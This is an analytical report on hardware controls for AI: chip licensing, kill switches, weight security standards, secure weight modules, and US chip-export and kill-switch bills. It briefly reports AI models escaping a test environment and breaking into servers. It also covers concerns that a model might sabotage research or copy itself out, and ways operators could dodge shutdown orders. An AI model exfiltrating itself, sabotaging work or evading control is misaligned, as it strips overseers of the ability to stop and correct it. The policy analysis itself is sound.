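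When a licence runs out, the chip stops, but the model's weights stay on the disk. Copying a 1 TB model over a 10-gigabit connection takes less than a quarter of an hour, so an operator that expected to be refused a new licence could move the model long before the chips stopped. One server with eight unlicensed B200s would have enough memory to run it, though not enough capacity to serve millions of users.

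Licensing is therefore better at stopping a large training run, which needs thousands of accelerators, than at retiring a finished model. Even for training, it would take years to become effective. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that older accelerators remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation goes on sale. Those accelerators could run an existing model for even longer.

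Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only particular weights or approved workloads. A regulator could then withdraw one model without shutting down a whole data centre. The blocks would need a reliable way to identify the model being run, a problem Petrie leaves to later work. Chips without blocks would still run any copy of the model.

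## Protecting frontier weights: the SL5 standard and the secure weight module

A chip that stops working without a licence does not protect the model weights stored on disk, which a thief can copy and run elsewhere. Security specialists who advise AI companies have concentrated on preventing this theft. They now want tamper protection in the accelerators, and some want a device that would hold and run a whole model the way an HSM holds and uses a key.

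### Five levels of attacker

Most of this work uses the five security levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who attack opportunistically, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable ones.

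RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2, but does not require protection against them until SL3. It groups disgruntled employees with well-known hacking groups because stopping either takes a similar investment. In this scheme, an insider is someone who works against the company. RAND studied only the theft of weights, so it did not consider how to stop a company from using its own model.

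Weights are well suited to this kind of protection because they take up terabytes and most staff can work with a model through an interface without seeing them. The model's design is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it. A later RAND report applies the same security levels to techniques and design knowledge, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people.

A kill switch that deleted every copy of a model's weights would only delay a company that kept its engineers and chips, because the company could train a similar model again. The delay would be expensive. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

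In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. According to SecurityWeek, RAND suggested that the necessary measures could take five years. These measures included new hardware that would keep the weights encrypted while still letting the model run.

### Tamper protection in the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). This version covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and new chips.

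The adversary in the draft is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades. That budget would pay for hundreds of laboratories like the one Huang thought could probably extract a key from almost any permanent storage.

The draft requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds confidential data unencrypted. That includes the computing cores and memory as well as the root of trust, because the chip computes on unencrypted weights.

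However, the draft does not require an accelerator to delete anything when it detects tampering. Each company chooses its own mechanisms after assessing its risks, and the response "may include zeroization of sensitive data". Thiergart and colleagues do not explain why they left this open, but the risk of sabotage would be a good reason. They expect some states to want to stop a rival's AI work as well as steal it, and an automatic wipe would give those states a way to stop it.

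Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on the server CPU's confidential computing to isolate their memory and verify their code. An attacker who defeats the CPU's protection can therefore undermine the GPU's too, as the TEE.fail researchers did in 2025. The draft requires accelerators that enforce their own limits on what the rest of the server can read, even if an attacker controls the server's software.

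An accelerator that did all this could still leak weights through operations it permits. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could chain authorised operations together to extract data. Bond and Clayton exploited the same kind of weakness in the IBM 4758.

The draft mentions two possible remedies. Firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, as in the research design Ascend-CC. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that these leak nothing, separately or together. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether either remedy would be practical for training and research, which change more often than answering prompts does.

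Chip makers have to build these features in before they finalise a chip's design, so AI companies need to ask for them years in advance. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

### A sealed module that runs the model

A secure weight module would go further and keep the weights inside a sealed device for as long as the model is in use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as tamper-resistant hardware that stores a model and does all the model's calculations internally. Prompts go in and answers come out through a narrow interface that has no command for reading the weights.

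The module would need a new kind of accelerator, built only to run transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. It would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy data. Its memory would have a write-once store for the weights and a separate area for prompts, intermediate results and answers, with only fixed pathways between them. A separate monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything other than a valid operation.

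Gekker and colleagues hope that engineers could mathematically prove some of the security properties of such a simple device. That is probably impractical for an ordinary processor, which has billions of transistors and a far more complicated design.

The module would close the main gap in using an HSM to protect a model, because readable weights would not have to leave the sealed device. In other respects, it would be much harder to build than an HSM:

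| | HSM | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|
| Secret inside | Keys, often only a few dozen bytes each | Weights, up to terabytes |
| Work done inside | Signing, encrypting and decrypting | Running the whole model |
| What comes out | Signatures and processed data | Answers, which others can use to train an imitation |
| Heat | Up to about 23 watts for IBM's 4767 | Probably hundreds of watts or more, if it is to match a GPU |
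| What a tamper response must erase | Keys | Keys and any readable weights |
| Security standard | FIPS 140-3, up to Level 4 | A stricter specification that nobody has yet written |
| Control of the device's keys | Usually starts with the vendor | Undecided |
| Availability | On sale for decades | Probably several years away |

Model size alone would complicate the design. A 1 TB model would need at least six modules, each with as much memory as a B200, or one enclosure around several accelerators. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 percent. They expect the new accelerator to limit performance more than the security features do.

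The model's answers may be harder to protect than the module's casing. A well-designed signature reveals practically nothing about the key that made it, but someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to behave similarly, a technique called distillation. The module could make this harder by withholding the model's reasoning, adding a little noise to its outputs or monitoring questions for suspicious patterns. Gekker and colleagues regard distillation as an open problem that designers must address before the module can deliver its full benefit.

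They also write that decades of cryptographic research made HSM operations provably safe, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI. This is generous to HSMs, because even if the cryptography was sound, keys could still be extracted through IBM's command set in 2001. A narrow interface gives designers fewer commands to check, but they can still get one wrong.

Gekker and colleagues are firmer on tamper response than the SL5 draft. They want the specification to include active intrusion detection and key deletion, along with defences against attackers who measure a device's power use or electromagnetic signals. They consider FIPS 140-3 a useful foundation, but it was not explicitly designed with nation-states in mind.

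Deletion would work well if someone stole a module, but it would not by itself retire a model. The proposed accelerator can run a model but not train one, so the developer would train the model elsewhere and then load the weights. The developer would therefore have had a copy outside the module, and would probably keep one to load onto replacement modules. A smaller problem is that the write-once store would have to block new weights but still allow the tamper response to erase the old ones.

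### What the module might cost

Gekker and colleagues don't estimate the module's cost, but they cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop. If work had started when they published in July 2026, it would finish between early 2028 and mid-2030. Engineers would still have to combine the module with the new accelerator, so it could easily miss the SL5 Task Force's target.

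*AI Security Priorities* ranks the module eighth in importance but gives it a cost-effectiveness score of only 0.03, compared with 2.29 for a public collection of security advice. The score is a project's importance divided by the estimated effort and by the number of existing projects plus one. Effort includes the difficulty of organising the work as well as the money. Confidential computing ranks fourth in importance but scores even lower on cost-effectiveness, at 0.02.

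The importance ranking reflects strong enthusiasm from a minority. Fourteen experts attended the workshop where the projects were rated. Their marks were converted to points, with a five worth 100 and a four only 10. The module averaged 35.54, so between 28 and 41 percent of those who rated it must have given it a five.

These recommendations also come from a small, overlapping group of people. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav helped write both *AI Security Priorities* and RAND's 2024 report, and the SL5 draft thanks three other co-authors of *AI Security Priorities*, Vijay Bolina, Gil Gekker and Omer Nevo. Gekker, Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Because of the overlap, agreement between the three documents is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected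 groups would be.

### People, exits and chips

The SL5 draft does not rely on tamper protection alone. It puts the systems with direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. The building has to meet standards based on those for American intelligence facilities. Several of the draft's other safeguards deal with people who have legitimate access:

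| Safeguard | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Vetting tiers | Five levels, from ordinary staff to custodians of the weights. The top two levels include interviews with candidates and their references. |
| Two-person integrity | Two authorised people must be present in secure areas at all times. Only people at the top level may enter without an escort. |
| Dual authorisation | Two people must approve each sensitive operation. For operations on weights, one must be a top-level custodian. |
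| Outbound bandwidth limit | Hardware caps how fast any data can leave the weight enclave. |
| Sample testing of chips | The company tests some accelerators before accepting a delivery, for instance to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware. |

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company's vetting is enough against a state. Government investigators can look into a candidate's finances and foreign contacts, and lying to them can be a crime. The draft imitates the US government's disclosure form using sources companies can lawfully consult, but its drafters think companies may eventually need the government's help. They are also unsure how far companies can monitor staff under California and Illinois privacy laws.

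The bandwidth limit is a better complement to tamper response because it works even if nobody notices the theft. It relies on the weights being much larger than the model's useful output. At one megabit per second, copying a 1 TB model would take about 93 days, but the same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of plain English a second.

Ninety-three days is still short for an adversary that can spend years. A limit of 20 kilobits per second would extend the copying time to more than 12 years, but would allow only about 400 words of output a second. That might be too little for a company running thousands of AI researchers at once. The draft suggests sending out only final results, without the model's reasoning, and does not yet specify a limit.

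RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A diode can stop weights from leaving through the channel that carries prompts in, but answers must still leave through another channel.

These protections don't help if the accelerator itself is compromised. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses "all other security mechanisms". They ask chip makers to guard against this during design and production, and AI companies to inspect critical parts with X-rays and other tests. Testing a sample of chips would show whether the security features work as specified, but a chip with a dormant back door could pass every test.

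Under the draft, security also depends on the chip maker after delivery, because accelerators accept any firmware the manufacturer has signed. The draft does not require anything like the IBM 4758's option to destroy a customer's secrets when unapproved firmware arrives.

### Whom the safeguards protect

The company runs almost all of these safeguards itself. It decides which models need SL5 protection, vets the custodians, sets the bandwidth limit and selects the operations that need two approvals. Its own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance, even against outside attackers.

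This is a sensible way to stop a spy or a dishonest employee, because the company wants to catch them. It would not stop a company whose management wanted to evade a shutdown order, because both people approving an export of the weights could be following the same instruction. The draft also allows transfers that exceed the bandwidth limit to leave on encrypted storage devices.

The NIST draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), also leaves out the public. Published for comment in July, it describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which customers, model owners and data centre operators each need protection from the others. It does not discuss how a regulator could restrain all three.

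NIST's draft also says little about tampering. It mentions tampering with infrastructure as a risk when several customers share a data centre, and says that a hardware root of trust helps prevent it. It does not discuss tamper sensors or key deletion. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to a separate project, so the omission does not mean that NIST has rejected either measure.

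Guo and Tomlinson say that confidential computing keeps data isolated from the data centre's own operators. Since the attacks of 2025, that is safe to assume only if the operators do not tamper with the hardware.

Both drafts treat AI systems as insiders. Guo and Tomlinson include autonomous agents because they can act so independently. Thiergart and colleagues worry that a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They expect their defences against states to help, since a bandwidth limit slows a model as much as a spy, but they leave AI-specific measures for a later version. The company and the public share more of an interest here, because neither wants the model to escape.

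Some of these safeguards could also restrain the company if an outsider took part. A regulator could appoint one of the two people who must approve an export, or hold the only means of raising the bandwidth limit. Gekker and colleagues suggest that secure weight modules could help countries verify each other's commitments about how they use models. The countries would first have to agree on who controls the modules' keys, a question Gekker and colleagues say designers must settle early.

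Weight enclaves could also make deletion more reliable. If a model stayed in them from the start of training, the company would have a short list of places to look for copies, and an inspector could check that list against the logs. But the goals of the SL5 draft include keeping models available as well as secret, which gives the company good reason to keep backups in more than one building. A regulator who wanted a deletion to be permanent would have to control those backups too.

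## The chip vendor and the state as holders of the switch

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. The H20 is one of Nvidia's less advanced accelerators, and the Trump administration had only recently let the company sell it in China again. Security plans for AI usually assume that the operator can trust the chip vendor. In this dispute, the customers' government suspected both Nvidia and the US government behind it.

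### The H20 dispute

The Cyberspace Administration of China said it had summoned Nvidia because American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and because American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (quoted in TRT World, 2025). The regulator did not name the experts. The story spread quickly on Chinese social media, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

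The regulator published no technical evidence. Even if Nvidia had a mature way to shut chips down, that would not show that the H20 contained it. The claim of maturity is also doubtful, because a 2026 survey of hardware governance still found no working prototype of an off-switch built into a chip. Some Chinese experts were more cautious. According to CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, discussed what would happen if the chips "really have" back-door risks.

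Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia has not explained most of the control registers that Gu and colleagues found in the H100, a chip of the same generation. This makes the claim hard for an outsider to check, though it is not evidence of a back door.

By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing may have had motives other than fear of a hidden switch, such as helping Chinese chip makers. Still, a cautious buyer has some reason to act without proof of a switch, because a government that had one would probably save it for a crisis.

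### Nvidia's case against building one

Nvidia followed its denial with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argues that a hard-wired kill switch would be a permanent flaw that the chip's owner could not remove, and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security relies on several layers of protection, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Medical scanners and air-traffic systems use Nvidia's GPUs, as do AI data centres, so the harm could spread widely.

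Reber compares a kill switch on AI chips to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Reber considers a phone's remote-wipe feature different because it is optional software that the user controls.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could obtain a copy of each chip's key and read what its owner had encrypted. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and its back door made users distrust it. The comparison with a kill switch is partly fair, because both give somebody other than the owner a secret that works on a huge number of devices. But a spy could use a stolen Clipper key for years without anyone noticing, while the owner of a disabled chip would notice at once.

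The argument is strongest against a secret or hard-wired switch. It is less reassuring about Nvidia itself, because a government could order the company to revoke a GPU's certificate or to issue a signed firmware update like the one Petrie proposed in 2024, which would make existing chips stop working unless they had a licence.

These powers fall short of a remote kill switch. The owner has to install the update, and a GPU with a revoked certificate can still run in its ordinary mode. But because Nvidia has these powers, a buyer who accepts its denial must still trust its future updates.

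### What the Chip Security Act requires

The American proposals that alarmed China's regulator were mainly about smuggling. In July 2025, the White House's AI plan called for exploring location checks on advanced chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Senator Tom Cotton had already introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate in May, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a matching bill in the House.

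No published version of the bill orders chip makers to install a kill switch, but the original could have led to one. It required the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the department judged such a method appropriate, it would have had to require exported chips to include the method within two years. Slowing or disabling a smuggled chip would count as modifying its functionality.

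A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated two weeks before China summoned Nvidia, added a clause about kill switches. Huizenga kept a similar clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a later version apparently written for the annual defence bill.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
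|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on exported AI chips | A reliable way to tell whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Methods | Any feasible technique that verifies location | Options include site audits, company attestations and location signals |
| Disabling a chip | Commerce must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch |
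| Later security features | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

Supporters overstate the new clause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the act as an order to require them. Huizenga's amendment would also let Commerce study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use and then require further features. The department would keep its other export-control powers. A court might decide that Congress did not want a kill switch, but a foreign buyer would have good reason to prefer an actual ban.

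The amendment also does not apply to chips inside the United States. It might help catch a smuggler, but it would not prevent an American developer from running a model after an order to stop.

### Locating a chip without being able to stop it

Chip makers worry most about the option of a location signal, or "ping". A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which sends back an authenticated reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so an exchange with a chip 50 miles (80 km) away takes at least 0.8 milliseconds. An operator can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

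The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. A software update could add the feature, and the software could not slow or stop the chip. The method depends on the chip's key staying secret, since a reply is useful only if it comes from the right chip.

Even without a switch, the location data could be sensitive. The Action Fund argues that companies would hold the data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. But Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and make companies supply the necessary information. A foreign military would probably object to its rival having such a list.

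Industry groups objected to the bill on practical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that adding location checks would create vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips.

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, gave a different account of Nvidia's private position in November. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this depends on the word of one supporter of the bill. The account is plausible because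 the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". Even if the feature is easy to build, it may still be untested on hundreds of thousands of chips.

Foster also plans a stricter bill for the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and somebody would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. A government could then stop a chip by refusing the licence. People who fear that location checks are a first step towards a kill switch can now cite a cosponsor's stated plans.

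### Who would do the checking

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the aim was to keep exported chips from the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

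The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the act, costing $12 million through 2031. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Ten people could not check shipments on that scale themselves, so Commerce would depend heavily on reports from exporters and the companies that run the chips.

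This gives the vendor and the operator a large part in policing themselves. The Action Fund itself argues that chip companies profit from every sale wherever the chip ends up. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, adds that the committee's version requires periodic audits but does not require them to be random. An operator that knew an audit's date could move smuggled chips beforehand.

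By November, negotiators were considering the act and two other chip measures for the annual defence bill. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates thought the measures were more likely to pass after allegations that Nvidia's chief executive had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Those allegations are not evidence about the chips.

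On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the package.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Another American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the operator control of the switch. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers.

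The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, according to Sweezy (2026), in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. The company must also operate the technology, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill therefore appears to exclude a company that keeps its most powerful model entirely for its own use.

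A bipartisan bill would require the developers it covers to be able to stop a model from answering, suspend risky accounts, cut off users' access and shut the system down completely. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow a model or shut it down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill exempts incidents during red-teaming, the deliberate testing of a system for dangerous behaviour. Depending on how the final text defines red-teaming, the exemption could cover incidents like the one that prompted the bill.

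Neither Sweezy nor James reports that special hardware is required. A company can do everything on the list with the software that already runs its service, without a sealed device or a new chip. It could also restart the model at any time.

The bill therefore depends on the company obeying the order, and the fine might not be enough to ensure that. At the maximum rate, the fine would come to $7.3 billion a year. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would owe that much after 25 days. One with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could treat the fine as a cost of staying open.

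An advantage of leaving the switch with the operator is that its staff could telephone the department to check whether an order was forged before shutting anything down. Nobody can make that check if the chip stops whenever it receives a valid signature.

### A switch as a means of sabotage

A regulator wants a switch that works even if the operator resists. Anyone who steals the signing key, bribes its custodian or compels the company that holds it gets the same power as the regulator, and the operator cannot block their malicious commands either. Reber's objection is therefore hard to answer with promises of better security, because a saboteur would use the same feature that the regulator needs.

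How much harm a saboteur could do depends on the type of switch. Suppose an enemy triggers the switches in 100,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each:

- If the switch permanently disables the chips, the owner loses $3 billion of hardware and has to wait for replacements.
- If it deletes the keys to the model weights, the chips still work and the owner can reload the model, but only from a backup that the deletion did not affect.
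- If it makes the chips wait for a new licence, they can start again once someone issues one.

A company would be reckless to accept remote key deletion without keeping a backup of the keys, but it could also use the backup to undo a lawful deletion. Someone independent of both the company and the regulator could instead hold the backup and decide whether a deletion was legitimate.

Designers have four main replies to the danger of sabotage. They can leave out the remote trigger, divide authority over it, publish the design or let customers take chips apart to check them. Each reply protects against different insiders:

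| Possible saboteur | Most useful reply | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A custodian who misuses one signing key | No remote trigger, or a quorum | Several custodians may take orders from the same person |
| A vendor that designs in a hidden trigger | Open design, with samples to confirm that the chips match it | A subtle flaw may look like a mistake |
| A factory that alters the chips | Physical sampling | The sample may miss a change made to only a few chips |
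| A firmware signer | A quorum for updates that includes the customer | The customer can also block necessary repairs |
| A government that can compel the vendor | No remote trigger, or a quorum outside that government's control | The government can still block new sales and repairs |

These replies protect the operator from whoever holds the switch. None of them stops an operator from ignoring a lawful order, and some make a legitimate shutdown harder.

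Leaving out the remote trigger protects most completely against a stolen key, because there is no command to forge. The FlexHEG design takes this approach by separating its tamper response from anything that receives outside commands. The location software in the Chip Security Act debate is a milder example, since it reports on the chip but cannot stop it. Without a remote trigger, however, a regulator needs some other way to stop an operator that refuses to cooperate.

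### Sharing the switch between governments

Dividing authority keeps the switch but makes it harder for one person or government to misuse. The details depend on whether the signers have to act to stop the chips or to keep them running. Suppose five governments hold one key each:

| Rule | Governments needed to stop the chips | Governments needed to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| A stop command needs four signatures | Four must sign | Two must refuse to sign |
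| A licence needs four signatures | Two must refuse to sign | Four must sign |
| A licence needs two signatures | Four must refuse to sign | Two must sign |

If five governments share the switch and any two can stop every chip, two hostile governments can sabotage the other three. If stopping the chips takes four, an operator with two friendly governments can keep its chips running. Better cryptography cannot remove this conflict, so the parties would have to decide whether they fear a wrongful shutdown more than a failure to shut down.

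A quorum of Nvidia, an American cloud company and the US Commerce Department would not reassure China's internet regulator, because Washington could compel both companies. China would probably want enough votes to block a shutdown of chips on its own territory, but the United States would be unlikely to grant that for a switch meant to control exports. Allies could agree on how to divide the votes more easily than rivals could, although the case for an outside check is strongest between rivals.

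### What a buyer can inspect

An open design is a good safeguard against a vendor secretly building in a switch, because the buyer's engineers can look for a hidden trigger. They can also look for weaknesses that a third party could exploit. The Clipper chip used secret algorithms, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out, so outsiders had less to examine. To open its designs, Nvidia would have to publish far more than it does now, including details it may regard as trade secrets.

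Publishing a design does not show that the factory followed it, so a buyer would also need the random scans that Petrie and Aarne propose. A buyer that distrusts the vendor should choose the chips to scan from its own stock and use its own laboratory, because the vendor could supply a specially prepared sample.

Sampling chips, like inspecting sealed enclosures, is better at detecting plans for mass sabotage than a plan to disable one data centre. If a factory had put a recognisable trigger in 10 percent of the chips sold to a country, examining 50 random chips would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If it had altered only 1 percent, the chance would be about 39 percent. A saboteur who wanted to cripple a whole country's AI industry would probably have to alter enough chips for a modest sample to include one, and the examiners would find the sabotage provided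 they could recognise the change.

A later firmware update can still change how a chip behaves without altering its circuits. A buyer that distrusts the vendor could insist on approving each update, much as IBM's customers could with the 4758. But a buyer that operates the chips under a legal restriction could use that right to refuse an update that closed a loophole. An independent body would have to judge whether the buyer refused for security reasons or to evade the restriction, and both governments would have to trust that body's engineers.
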